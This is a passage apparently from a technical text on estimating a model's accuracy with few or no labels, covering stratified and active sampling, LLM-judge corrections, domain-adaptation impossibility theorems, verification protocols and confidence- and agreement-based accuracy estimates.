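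Real judges give graded scores, so a correction can still help a little within strata. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using three datasets of human preferences between model answers, and 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems, which people had checked against the cited evidence. Since everything was already labelled, they could hide the labels, reveal a quarter of them by different sampling methods, and compare each estimate with the known value.

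On the preference data, sampling without score strata had a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than sampling from ten strata per group. Without strata, a fitted correction reduced the error by 5% to 38%. With ten strata, even the best possible linear correction, calculated from all the hidden labels, reduced it by only another 1% to 3.5%, because the two methods mostly used the same information. Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional stratified sampling, which has no coefficient to estimate and does little harm if the scores are worthless. When they shuffled the scores at random, the error was close to that of sampling without strata.

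If almost every forecast in a stratum has the same loss, a few labels are enough to estimate the stratum's average loss, so proportional sampling can waste labels there. *Neyman allocation* instead makes nₕ proportional to Nₕ times the standard deviation of the losses in the stratum. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.28 and 0.31, so the best split is 66 and 234 labels, a negligible improvement over the proportional split of 72 and 228.

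The assessor doesn't know these standard deviations in advance. Liu, Zou and colleagues estimated them from the judge's stated confidence. Across the 19 systems, the mean squared error ranged from 50% lower than with proportional sampling to 72% higher. In one of the cases with higher error, the judge rated every answer in the top stratum as almost certain to be supported by its evidence, but people judged only 77% of them to be supported. The rule therefore cut that stratum's quota from 25 labels to 5, even though its labels varied a great deal.

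Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) achieved steadier gains in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*. To decide which questions to label for one model, they had a smaller or weaker model answer every question ten times. They sorted the questions into five strata by how much the meaning of these answers varied, and gave more labels to strata where the answers disagreed. On four benchmarks with known answers, this matched the precision of random sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels. On a benchmark of academic questions, 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 chosen at random.

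The results may be steadier partly because their rule is cautious. It adds a constant of 0.75 to an estimated standard deviation that can't exceed 0.5, so no stratum is sampled at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another. Experiments by Liu, Zou and colleagues also suggest that caution helps. Exaggerating the judge's confidence before setting the quotas increased the error in 26 of 27 configurations, while lowering it reduced the error in 20.

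### Active testing

*Active testing* goes further and gives every item its own chance of selection. Suppose the assessor draws items with replacement, choosing item i with probability qᵢ each time. The estimate is

L̂ₐ = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ / (N qᵢ).

An item twice as likely to be drawn as under equal sampling counts half as much. Each term has expected value Σ qᵢ × ℓᵢ/(N qᵢ) = L, provided that every item with a loss above zero could be drawn. The weights 1/(N qᵢ) are exact because the assessor chose the qᵢ. When the labels instead come from a different distribution, the assessor has to estimate the weights.

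If the assessor could make qᵢ proportional to ℓᵢ, every term would equal L and a single label would give the exact answer. This is impossible, because it requires knowing all the losses first. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, therefore use a second model, the *surrogate*, to predict each item's loss, and sample in proportion to the predictions. They draw without replacement and can update the surrogate after every label. If M is the total number of labels, the item drawn at step m has the weight

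1 + ((N − M)/(N − m)) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1),

where q is the probability it had at that step. Under equal sampling, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1.

Kossen and colleagues tested image classifiers this way, using several networks together as the surrogate. For the same precision, they needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two simpler image collections, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object. But when they sampled according to the tested model's own uncertainty, they did worse than random sampling for one network trained on only 250 images. When a model is confidently wrong, its worst mistakes have a low predicted loss, so the assessor rarely picks them, and any that are picked have very large weights.

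With the firm's judge, sampling rejected forecasts three times as often as passed ones is close to the best ratio and reduces the standard error from 2.6 to 2.1 points. Sampling them 20 times as often raises the standard error to 3.7 points, because each wrong forecast that the judge passed then has a weight of about 5.6.

| Method, with 300 labels | Standard error (points) | Plain labels for the same precision |
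|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | 2.6 | 300 |
| Judge plus correction, b = 1 | 1.8 | about 630 |
| Judge plus correction, best b | 1.7 | about 670 |
| Strata by verdict, proportional | 1.7 | about 670 |
| Weighted sampling, ratio 3 to 1 | 2.1 | about 440 |
| Weighted sampling, ratio 20 to 1 | 3.7 | about 150 |

Liu, Liu and colleagues found that versions of Kossen and colleagues' estimator did not beat random sampling on any of the four benchmarks for the text-generating models they studied. They attribute this to the weights, which become large when the surrogate is confident in an answer and the tested model is not.

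*Active statistical inference* combines unequal sampling with the correction from prediction-powered inference, so only the judge's mistakes need reweighting. The method can still fail in the same way. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports a case in which active sampling was less precise than equal sampling with the same budget, and proposes a more robust rule. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* also describes the method as brittle when the uncertainty estimates are noisy, and learns a smooth sampling rule instead. When Liu, Zou and colleagues adapted the robust rule to their 19 systems, it beat equal sampling with the same estimator for 18 of them, but beat proportional stratified sampling for only four.

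### Exact and approximate intervals

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval for each of these estimates. In the example, the interval extends 5.1 points either side of the estimate for the plain audit and 3.5 points with the correction. These intervals are asymptotic, as are the standard ones of Angelopoulos and colleagues.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee at any sample size, but it makes using the judge look harmful. A zero–one loss lies in an interval of length 1, while a correction can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the bound doubles from 7.8 points to 15.7 with 300 labels. The judge helps because most corrections are zero, but the bound doesn't reflect this. For their finite-sample intervals, Angelopoulos and colleagues instead use a method by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that adapts to the observed variance and needs only a known limit on the size of the values.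 A version of this method covers random samples from a fixed set.

The asymptotic intervals are least reliable when the judge agrees with every label in the sample. A judge that is wrong on 10% of the set will agree with all of 30 random labels about 4% of the time. Every correction is then zero, and so is the estimated error of the correction. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the labelled sample for each system or condition compared, one where the judge was slightly too generous and one where it was slightly too harsh. He also recommends at least 30 random labels per condition, and his software reports no corrected results with fewer than 15.

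Intervals can also be too narrow when early labels determine how many more each stratum gets. Liu, Zou and colleagues spent part of the budget on a pilot sample, used it to set the remaining quotas, and then averaged all the labels in each stratum. The pilot's results affected how many more labels a stratum received, and therefore how much weight they had in its average. This biased some estimates by up to 1.8 points, and nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system. With quotas based only on the judge's scores, which the researchers could fix before seeing any labels, the intervals contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time. A compromise between the two kinds of quota gave more accurate estimates than the score-based quotas for 17 of the 19 systems, but its intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

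## Why learning a predictor that generalises is harder

Learning a predictor for next year's questions involves two problems that an audit does not. The learner must search a class of rules, and a richer class requires more labels. The labels available before the year begins also come from past questions, which may carry no information about the new ones.

### The cost of searching a class

The union bound was useless when it had to cover every possible list of answers to the 10,000 questions, but a limited VC dimension makes the number of lists much smaller. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class with VC dimension d produces at most (eN/d)^d different lists of answers to N questions, if N is at least d. For N = 10,000 and d = 10, this is about e⁷⁹. At 95% confidence, the union bound then gives a half-width of 0.1 with about 4,140 labels, compared with 184 for a single list fixed in advance.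 With d = 100, the same half-width requires about 28,000 labels, which is more than the number of questions.

A simple example shows that growth with d is unavoidable, even though union bounds are often pessimistic. Suppose the firm sorts its questions into d equally common categories, and the class contains every rule that gives the same answer to all questions in a category. The VC dimension is d, because these rules can label one question from each category in every possible way.

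If the category fully determines the answer, the learner only has to see each category once. After n random labelled questions, a share (1 − 1/d)ⁿ of the categories is still unseen. The learner guesses on these and is wrong half the time, so the expected error is ½(1 − 1/d)ⁿ. Reducing this to 5% takes about 2.3d labels.

Now suppose that each category has a usual answer, but only 60% of its questions resolve that way. The best rule in the class is wrong 40% of the time, and choosing the less common answer for a category raises the error there by 20 percentage points. To come within 5 points of the best rule, the learner must find the usual answer for at least three quarters of the categories. The majority of 9 labels is wrong 27% of the time and the majority of 11 is wrong 25% of the time, so the learner needs about 11 labels per category.

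| Categories (VC dimension) | Learning, category determines answer | Learning, 60% resolve the usual way | Audit to within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 110 | 738 |
| 1,000 | 2,300 | 11,000 | 738 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.3 million | 11 million | 738 |

With only ten categories, learning takes fewer labels than the audit, partly because the learning figures are for the average error, while the audit's bound holds with 95% probability.

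If the class contains a perfect rule, the number of labels needed is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, where ε is the allowed error (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025, *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*). If no rule in the class is perfect, the denominator in the standard result is ε² instead.

These figures assume that the labels come from the target distribution, which is usually the best source. Pérez-Guijarro proves that there are exceptions when the learner has limited computing time. His proof assumes that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. In one of his constructions, a secret key of n bits determines the correct answer to every n-bit input. On n special inputs, the answers are the bits of the key, so a learner who trains on those inputs can read off the key and answer every other input. With n = 100, random inputs practically never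 include a special one, and working out the key from the other answers would take too long.

### When source labels reveal nothing about the target

A learner often has plenty of labelled source cases but only unlabelled inputs from the target. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied which assumptions would guarantee success in that position. They considered three:

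- *Covariate shift*, as defined earlier.
- *Small divergence*: the two input distributions look alike to the class. For any two rules in the class, the share of inputs on which they disagree is nearly the same in the source and the target. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these shares.
- *Small joint error*: some rule in the class does well on both distributions. The joint error is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule attains.

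Covariate shift together with small divergence is not enough. The proof uses a construction that is easy to write out with whole numbers.

Suppose each input x is a number from 1 to 1,000, and the class contains a rule "answer yes if x is below t" for each threshold t. The source distribution is uniform over the 500 odd numbers, all of which have the correct answer no. The target distribution is uniform over the 500 even numbers.

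Two threshold rules disagree exactly on the numbers between their thresholds. Odd and even numbers alternate, so their counts in any such interval differ by at most one out of 500. This makes the divergence 0.004, and a long enough list of numbers would make it arbitrarily small.

In one possible world, A, the correct answer for every even number is no, and in another, B, it is yes. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no number occurs in both distributions, so no number changes its answer. The learner sees labelled odd numbers and unlabelled even numbers, and these data are identical in both worlds.

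Suppose the learner returns a predictor that predicts yes for a share s of the even numbers. Its target error is s in world A and 1 − s in world B. These errors add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. Therefore, for any learning method and any sample sizes, the target error is at least 50% with probability at least one half in at least one of the two worlds. Yet each world has a threshold rule with zero target error, "always no" in world A and "always yes" in world B.

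An audit of the predictor's answers on target cases works equally well in both worlds, because it needs none of the three assumptions.

The source and target in this example have no inputs in common, but Ben-David and colleagues argue that giving the missing inputs a very small probability in the source would change little. If one source case in a million is an even number, a sample of 10,000 source cases has only about a 1% chance of containing one. They also point out that when there are far more possible inputs than sampled cases, the same input will rarely occur in both samples. Almost any pattern of labels is then consistent with covariate shift. This applies to the firm because next year's questions, with next year's headlines, will hardly ever match a past question word for word.

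### Why reweighting can help or hurt

A common remedy is to give more weight to source cases that resemble the target inputs. Ben-David and colleagues show that this can turn a total failure into a total success, or the reverse.

Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct answer is yes below 0.7, no from 0.7 to 0.9, and yes again above 0.9. The predictor must again be a threshold rule, and no such rule fits all three regions. A threshold of 0.7 has the lowest source error, because it gets only the tenth of inputs above 0.9 wrong. All target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1, where this rule is always wrong.

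If the correct answer for every target input is yes, the rule with threshold 0.7 gets them all wrong. A learner who reweights uses only the source cases above 0.9, chooses a threshold of 1, and gets all the target inputs right.

If the correct answer for the target inputs is instead no, the ordinary rule gets every one right and the reweighted rule gets every one wrong. The labelled source cases and unlabelled target inputs are the same as before, so they can't show whether reweighting will help.

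Covariate shift fails in this second case because inputs above 0.9 have different answers in the source and the target. Combining the example with the odd and even numbers restores it. The top tenth of the range becomes a set of closely spaced points that alternate between source and target. No input occurs in both distributions, so covariate shift holds whether the target answers are yes or no. The joint error is also fairly small either way, at 0.2 if the target answers are yes and 0.1 if they are no. Narrowing the regions at the top brings both figures as close to zero as one likes, but the learner still can't tell which answers are correct, so covariate shift together with small joint error is not enough either.

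### Conditions that suffice

Small divergence and small joint error are enough when they hold together. An inequality that Ben-David and other co-authors had proved in 2006 says that for any rule in the class,

target error ≤ source error + joint error + divergence.

If both added terms are small, ordinary training on the source data works without assuming covariate shift. Ben-David and colleagues call the covariate shift assumption in a sense irrelevant, because it can't replace either of the other two assumptions.

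A learner can estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs, but estimating the joint error usually takes some target labels, as Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*. With the odd and even numbers, the joint error is 0 in world A and 1 in world B, although the learner sees the same data in both. The guarantee therefore depends on a quantity that the learner can't determine from those data alone.

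Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, asked whether stronger assumptions about the inputs could take its place. They assumed covariate shift, zero divergence and a density ratio of at most 2, so that no input is more than twice as probable in the target as in the source. The class had only two rules, "always yes" and "always no", and one of them was perfect on the target. A single labelled target case would show which. Without one, Redko and colleagues report, the source and target samples must together contain at least

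√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|)

cases, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. For an error of at most 0.1 with probability 0.9 and a trillion possible inputs, this is about 775,000.

A simple example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the source is uniform over all inputs, half of which have the answer yes, in no discernible pattern. The target is uniform over either the yes half or the no half. An unlabelled target input helps only if the same input appears with its label in the source sample. As with shared birthdays in a group, a first match becomes likely when the number of cases is around the square root of the number of possibilities.

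A learner can manage with fewer cases if similar inputs tend to have the same answer, but it may still need many. With 20 features between 0 and 1 and a moderate limit on how fast the answers can vary (a Lipschitz constant of 3), a similar bound gives about 812,000 cases, and each additional feature doubles that number.

Most of these cases can be unlabelled. Ben-David and Urner analyse a method that divides the input space into small boxes, discards the labelled source cases from boxes that contain no target inputs, and fits a rule to the rest. It succeeds if the class contains a rule that is perfect on the target, with a margin between yes and no cases, and if the source covers the regions where the target inputs are. The number of labelled source cases needed then depends on the VC dimension in the usual way, but the number of unlabelled target inputs needed still grows exponentially with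 the number of features.

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, replace divergence with a measure of how well the source covers the target locally. They compare the probability that the two distributions give to a small ball of radius r around a target input. If the source probability is at least some constant times r^γ times the target probability, the pair has *transfer exponent* γ. When the density ratio is bounded, γ = 0 and learning from source labels is easiest. For the odd and even numbers, γ is infinite because a small enough ball around an even number contains no source cases.

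This measure allows some cases that the 2006 inequality rules out. For example, the source may be spread over a cube while the target lies on a plane through it. The divergence for linear rules is then large, but γ is only 1. Source labels are still useful here under covariate shift if the probability of a yes label changes smoothly with the input.

Kpotufe and Martinet also prove that even unlimited unlabelled data can't improve their learning rates. Ben-David and Urner assume that the learner knows a class of limited VC dimension containing a perfect rule for the target, and unlabelled inputs help such a learner find out which source cases to fit. Kpotufe and Martinet assume no such class, so the two results don't conflict.

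### What benchmarks have found

The theorems describe worst cases, and real shifts may be easier to handle. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, which uses seven image datasets to compare methods designed to generalise to new distributions. When they tuned ordinary training as carefully as the specialised methods, none of those methods beat it by a significant margin. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because a developer without target labels can't pick the settings that work best on the target.

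WILDS, which Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, used shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue images from a new hospital. Models trained in the ordinary way did substantially worse on the new distributions than on the old ones, and the specialised methods of the time did not close the gap.

A later study of tabular data, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tried converting each row into a numerical representation with a language model. This alone improved performance under shift only inconsistently. Adapting the resulting models with as few as 32 labelled target cases worked much better. (These results don't establish how the largest current models would compare, since they have trained on far more varied data.)

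### Checking that a predictor is nearly the best in its class

Suppose a client pays a company to train a model and wants to know how good it is. An audit on random target cases measures the model's error, but it is harder to find out whether another rule in the class would have been much better.

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) compares the number of labels needed to check a model with the number needed to learn one. If the client knows that the class contains a perfect rule, they can test the model on a random sample and accept it if the error is comfortably below ε. This takes on the order of 1/ε² labels for any class, while learning takes at least on the order of d/ε, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The gap can be arbitrarily large because d can be arbitrarily large.

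An error of 15% could be excellent or poor, depending on the lowest error achievable in the class. The client can easily measure the 15% but doesn't know that lowest error. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore let the client question the company, which may lie. A valid protocol must make the client very likely to accept a good model from an honest company and very unlikely to accept a bad one from a dishonest company.

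They found a class for which such a protocol takes far fewer labels than learning does. They also constructed a class for which the company's help reduces the number of labels needed by at most a logarithmic factor. For another class, the company has to choose which inputs to have labelled, but the client can check its work using only random cases. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) develops general tools for building such protocols and applies them to further classes.

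Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved a limit on the saving. For any class of VC dimension d, the client needs at least of order √d labels. The reason is again the birthday problem. Suppose there are d equally probable inputs, which the class can label in every possible way. Either each input has a fixed answer, in which case some rule in the class is perfect, or a coin toss decides the answer each time, in which case every rule is wrong half the time. The client can't tell these situations apart until the same input comes up twice. With a million inputs, a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 1,200 draws.

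They also give a class that reaches this limit, made up of rules that output yes on up to d intervals of a line and no elsewhere. The company divides the line into many short pieces of equal probability and reports how often the answer is yes in each. The client needs on the order of √d labels to check that the report is accurate, and can work out a nearly optimal rule from it. The number of labels the company needs to prepare the report grows faster than d², so the protocol shifts the labelling work to the company.

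### Assessing a training procedure

A firm that retrains its model every year may want to assess both this year's model and the procedure used to train it. Labelled cases kept out of training are enough to assess the model, but Luo and Barber prove that the procedure's expected risk is much harder to establish.

Their theorem covers any *black-box test*, which can run the training procedure as often as it likes, on real or invented data, but can't inspect how it works. The test has N labelled cases and tries to certify that the expected risk with n training cases is below a threshold τ. It must be trustworthy for every procedure and distribution, wrongly certifying a procedure with probability at most α. If the procedure's true expected risk is R and the largest possible risk is R_max, the probability that the test certifies it is at most about

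α · (1 + (τ − R)/(R_max − τ))^(N/n).

(The exact version replaces τ with τ(1 + (1/α − 1)/N), which makes little difference when N is large.)

Turtel and colleagues had 10,000 training questions and 1,265 test questions, so N/n was about 1.13. If these were independent draws from one distribution, with zero–one loss and R_max = 1, Hoeffding's inequality would put the fitted model's risk within 0.038 of its test error at 95% confidence. But under the same assumptions, a black-box test with α = 0.05 would have at most about an 11% chance of certifying that the training procedure beats coin tossing, even if the procedure never made a mistake. To have an 80% chance of certifying that a procedure with a risk of 0.1 is below 0.2, a test would need at least 23 times as many labelled cases as the procedure trains on, which here means more than 230,000.

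The formula follows from imagining a procedure with a hidden flaw. Suppose a small share c of all cases are triggers, and the procedure returns the worst possible model if its training data contain even one. Otherwise it behaves just like the good procedure. The probability that n training cases contain no trigger is (1 − c)ⁿ, and we can choose c so that the flawed procedure's expected risk is exactly τ:

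(1 − c)ⁿ = (R_max − τ)/(R_max − R).

A trustworthy test may certify this flawed procedure with probability at most α. With probability (1 − c)^N, none of the test's own cases is a trigger, and the test cannot distinguish the flawed procedure from the good one. It can therefore certify the good procedure with probability at most α/(1 − c)^N, which is the bound above. Retraining on the same cases doesn't help, because it doesn't reveal the triggers. This argument needs an unlimited supply of possible cases, since a test could otherwise try them all.

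When a loss has no upper limit, as with the logarithmic loss, a hidden flaw can cause an arbitrarily large loss, however rare the flaw is. Luo and Barber show that in this case no black-box test can certify a good procedure with probability greater than α.

A simple test comes close to the bound when N is a small multiple of n. It splits the data into batches of n + 1 cases, trains a model on n cases from each batch, tests it on the remaining case, and counts the mistakes. Cross-validation uses the data more thoroughly, but without further assumptions no method can do much better.

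An obvious assumption to add is *stability*, which means that removing one training case changes the loss on a new case only slightly on average. If this change is at most β, Luo and Barber show that, for a deterministic procedure, the risk of a fitted model differs from the procedure's expected risk by at most 2nβ on average, where n is the number of training cases. With 10,000 training cases, β must be at most one in a million for this bound to guarantee an average difference of no more than 0.02. The fitted models are then about equally good, so testing one is enough to assess the procedure.

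Weaker stability does not help. For losses between 0 and 1, the original bound still applies if the assumption allows β to be as large as 2/n, which is 0.0002 with 10,000 training cases. Many procedures, including some fairly simple ones, are less stable than that. The firm would also need a reason to believe its procedure is stable, and an earlier result by Kim and Barber shows that it is similarly difficult to establish stability with black-box tests.

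## Estimating accuracy with no labels from the new distribution

In December, the firm in the running example has its past questions with their answers, next year's 10,000 questions, and its own forecasts for them. A client considering buying the forecasts may ask how good they are, but there are no outcomes yet to audit them against. The firm has only labelled source cases and unlabelled target inputs, as the learner in the previous section did, so assessment loses its advantage over learning.

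If the chance of yes is q, a forecast of 0.8 has an expected Brier loss of 0.04q + 0.64(1 − q), or 0.64 − 0.6q. The firm can't calculate this loss without knowing q, and if it knew q, it could use q as the forecast. Only a forecast of 0.5 has a loss that the firm knows in advance.

### Why assessing is as hard as finding the best predictor

Garg and colleagues proved a general version of this for classifiers. They consider an assessor with unlimited data, who knows the full source distribution and the target distribution of inputs. The assessor can determine the accuracy of every classifier on the target distribution if and only if the data and the assumptions leave only one possible target probability of yes for each input.

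One direction is easy. If only one q is possible, the target error of a classifier f is

Σ P(x) · e(x),

where e(x) is q(x) if f answers no to x, and 1 − q(x) if f answers yes.

For the other direction, suppose that two functions q and q′ both fit everything the assessor knows, but differ on some inputs that occur in the target. Let f answer no wherever q is larger than q′ and yes wherever q is smaller. On every input where the two differ, f is more likely to be wrong if q is the truth. Its error under q exceeds its error under q′ by

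Σ P(x) · |q(x) − q′(x)|,

which is above zero. The data are the same in both cases, so the assessor can't tell which error is correct.

Knowing q also gives the best possible classifier, which answers yes whenever q(x) is above one half. A method that could assess any classifier without target labels would therefore need enough information to find the best one. The theorem applies to methods that must work for every classifier, but a particular classifier may be easier to assess. For example, in the earlier case of odd and even numbers, a predictor that answers yes to half of the even numbers has an error of 50% in both worlds.

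### One set of data, two error rates

Suppose x records whether news coverage of a question leans towards yes (x = 1) or no (x = 0), and the classifier answers x. Half of the past questions resolved yes. Coverage leaned towards yes for 90% of those and for 30% of the questions that resolved no. The source error is therefore 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%. Coverage leans towards yes for 78% of next year's questions, up from 60% of past questions.

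Under label shift, the 90% and 30% rates still hold, and only the share of yes outcomes, π, has changed. Since 78% of predictions in the target distribution are yes, 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.78, so π = 0.8. The target error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%.

Under covariate shift, the probability of yes given the coverage is the same in the target as in the source. In the source it is 0.45/0.60 = 75% when x = 1 and 0.05/0.40 = 12.5% when x = 0. The classifier is therefore wrong on 25% of the first group and 12.5% of the second, so the target error is 0.78 × 25% + 0.22 × 12.5% = 22.25%.

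The classifier has either improved or got worse since last year, and we could not tell which from any amount of further data of the same kind. Assessment is even harder than learning here, because answering x is the best rule under both assumptions. A learner could therefore choose the best rule without knowing how accurate it will be.

If these are the only two possibilities, the share of questions that resolve yes is either 80% or about 61%. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 210 randomly chosen outcomes would be enough to tell the two apart at 95% confidence.

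Garg and colleagues give a continuous version of the example, in which the inputs for each outcome follow a bell curve. They state that the two assumptions then give different errors for every classifier. This is slightly too strong. The errors of "always yes" and "always no" add up to 100% under either assumption, so whichever assumption gives a higher error for one gives a lower error for the other. Some threshold rule between these extremes must therefore have the same error under both assumptions.

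In practice, most methods for estimating performance assume that the distribution of outcomes given the input has not changed, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), which studies cases where the population changes and data quality also deteriorates. An analyst who assumes covariate shift can reweight the labelled source cases. For label shift, *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes finding the new outcome frequencies without any target outcomes as the hardest step. The estimators below are presented without an explicit assumption of this kind, but each is accurate only if something about the source also holds in the target.

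### Estimates from the model's confidence

Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer. A forecast of 0.8 means answering yes with 80% confidence, and a forecast of 0.1 means answering no with 90% confidence. *Average confidence* estimates accuracy as the mean confidence on the target inputs. This estimate is correct only if the model is neither overconfident nor underconfident on average on those inputs, which nobody can check without target outcomes.

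In the example, a model whose confidence matches its accuracy on the source has a confidence of 75% when x = 1 and 87.5% when x = 0. Its average confidence on the target is 77.75%, so the estimated error is 22.25%. This estimate is correct under covariate shift but too high under label shift, because the model is then underconfident on the target.

Many neural networks are overconfident even on source cases. Developers often correct this with *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant so that its confidence fits its accuracy on labelled source cases. Garg and colleagues used average confidence to estimate accuracy on satellite images from new years and regions. The estimate was off by 33.5 percentage points before this correction and 12.8 points after it.

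Fine-tuning can also distort a language model's confidence. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Miscalibration rose from 0.026 in the base model to 0.175 in the instruction-tuned version for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.012 to 0.286 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. A correction that uses no labels reduced the instruction-tuned models' miscalibration to 0.048 for Qwen and 0.142 for LLaMA, while temperature scaling with labels reduced it to 0.049 and 0.037.

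*Difference of confidences*, which Guillory and other researchers proposed in 2021, starts from the measured source accuracy:

estimated accuracy = source accuracy + (average target confidence − average source confidence).

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 80% and an average confidence of 90% on the source, and its average confidence falls to 82% on the target. Subtracting the 8-point fall from the source accuracy gives an estimated target accuracy of 72%, which is correct if the model is overconfident by 10 points on both distributions. With labelled data from several other shifts, an analyst can also fit a line that converts the change in confidence into a change in accuracy, but the line may not apply to a new kind of shift. Garg and colleagues fitted one on corrupted and re-collected images of familiar subgroups, such as dog breeds seen in training, and applied it to unfamiliar subgroups.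 Fitting the line reduced the average error from 24.4 points to 13.3, but their own method had an average error of 10.2 points without any fitting.

Their method, *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), has two steps:

1. On labelled source cases, find the threshold t for which the share of cases with confidence below t equals the error rate.
2. On the target inputs, take the share with confidence below t as the estimated error rate.

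For example, if a classifier is wrong on 20% of source cases and its confidence is below 0.65 on the same share of source cases, the threshold t is 0.65. If its confidence is below 0.65 on 32% of target inputs, the estimated error is 32%.

ATC is exact when the number of correct answers below the threshold equals the number of wrong answers above it, because the two kinds of mistake then cancel. Step 1 ensures this balance in the source, and ATC implicitly assumes that it also holds in the target.

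Garg and colleagues describe a simple situation in which ATC works. A classifier relies on one feature that always indicates the right answer and another that only tends to go with it, as grass tends to go with cows. The second feature is misleading in every case the classifier gets wrong and in every case below the threshold. If misleading cases become more common but are otherwise unchanged, the number of errors and the number of cases below the threshold grow by the same factor, so ATC remains correct. If the reliable feature also covers a narrower range of values than before, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

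In the news example, the threshold has to separate the least confident 20% of source cases from the rest. These are a third of the source cases with x = 1, and we have to pick them at random because all cases with x = 1 have the same confidence. A third of the target cases with x = 1 is 26% of all target cases, so ATC's estimated error is 26%, which is wrong under both label shift and covariate shift.

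On real data, it often did much better than this. With temperature scaling, its average error was 0.8 points on re-collected versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, compared with 6.0 points for average confidence. Its average error was 1.6 points on Amazon reviews by new customers and 2.7 points on the satellite images. But on four sets of images with unfamiliar subgroups, its average error was between 6.6 and 18.3 points.

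### Estimates from agreement between models

Whether two models give the same answer is observable without labels. If their mistakes are independent, agreement can even reveal their accuracy. Suppose three yes/no classifiers are right with probabilities a, b and c, all above one half, whatever the true outcome. The first two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

2 × (their rate of agreement) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

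The other two pairs give similar equations. If the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of cases, the only solution is that the classifiers are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. But models that learned from similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so they agree too often and the solution usually overestimates their accuracy. In the news example, two networks that both answer x always agree, although each is wrong at least 14% of the time.

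Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use agreement that does not require independent mistakes. They built on a discovery by Miller and other researchers, who in 2021 plotted the source accuracy of many models against their target accuracy. On many benchmarks the points lie almost exactly on a straight line, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. The plot uses the *probit* scale, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). Writing Φ⁻¹ for this conversion, the line is

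Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

An analyst can use a and b to calculate a new model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but fitting them to measured accuracies requires target labels. Baek and colleagues plotted how often pairs of neural networks agreed on the target distribution against how often they agreed on the source. When accuracy lay on a line, agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. An analyst can therefore fit a and b to the agreement rates, which require no target labels.

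CIFAR-10 is a collection of small images of ten kinds of object, and CIFAR-10.1 is a new test set for it, built by imitating the original procedure. For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with a source accuracy of 95%, this line gives a target accuracy of 88.6%, while the true accuracy line, with a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216, gives 87.9%.

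A refined version of the method also uses each model's own agreement with the others. For each pair of models, the average of their target accuracies on the probit scale should be

Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a · (average source accuracy − source agreement),

with everything in the brackets on the probit scale too. Three or more models give enough equations to solve for every model's accuracy. The average error was 1.1 points on CIFAR-10.1, 1.3 points on the satellite images and 2.1 points on a re-collected ImageNet test set. The models can even be snapshots of one network at different stages of training, though the average errors on the first and last of these datasets were then 2.2 and 3.6 points.

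Baek and colleagues stress that a user can check for failure by looking at whether the agreement rates form a line. On tissue images from a new hospital (Camelyon17) and wildlife photographs from new camera locations (iWildCam), neither agreement nor accuracy formed a line, and the estimates were off by about 5 points on average, compared with about 12 for ATC. The check is limited because the agreement and accuracy lines coincided only for neural networks, not for random forests or other older kinds of model.

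Agreement rates depend only on the models' answers, so they don't change with the true outcomes. If a new central bank governor's decisions make every forecasting model wrong in the same way, the models still agree as much as before. The link between the two lines has been observed empirically, but the identifiability theorem implies that it must fail under some shifts.

### A bound from the worst plausible critic

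Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, set out to find an upper limit on the error instead of a best guess. For two classifiers h and h′, they define the *disagreement discrepancy* as

Δ(h, h′) = (share of target inputs on which they disagree) − (share of source inputs on which they disagree).

If we treat the true outcomes as a classifier y\*, then disagreeing with y\* is the same as being wrong. It follows directly that

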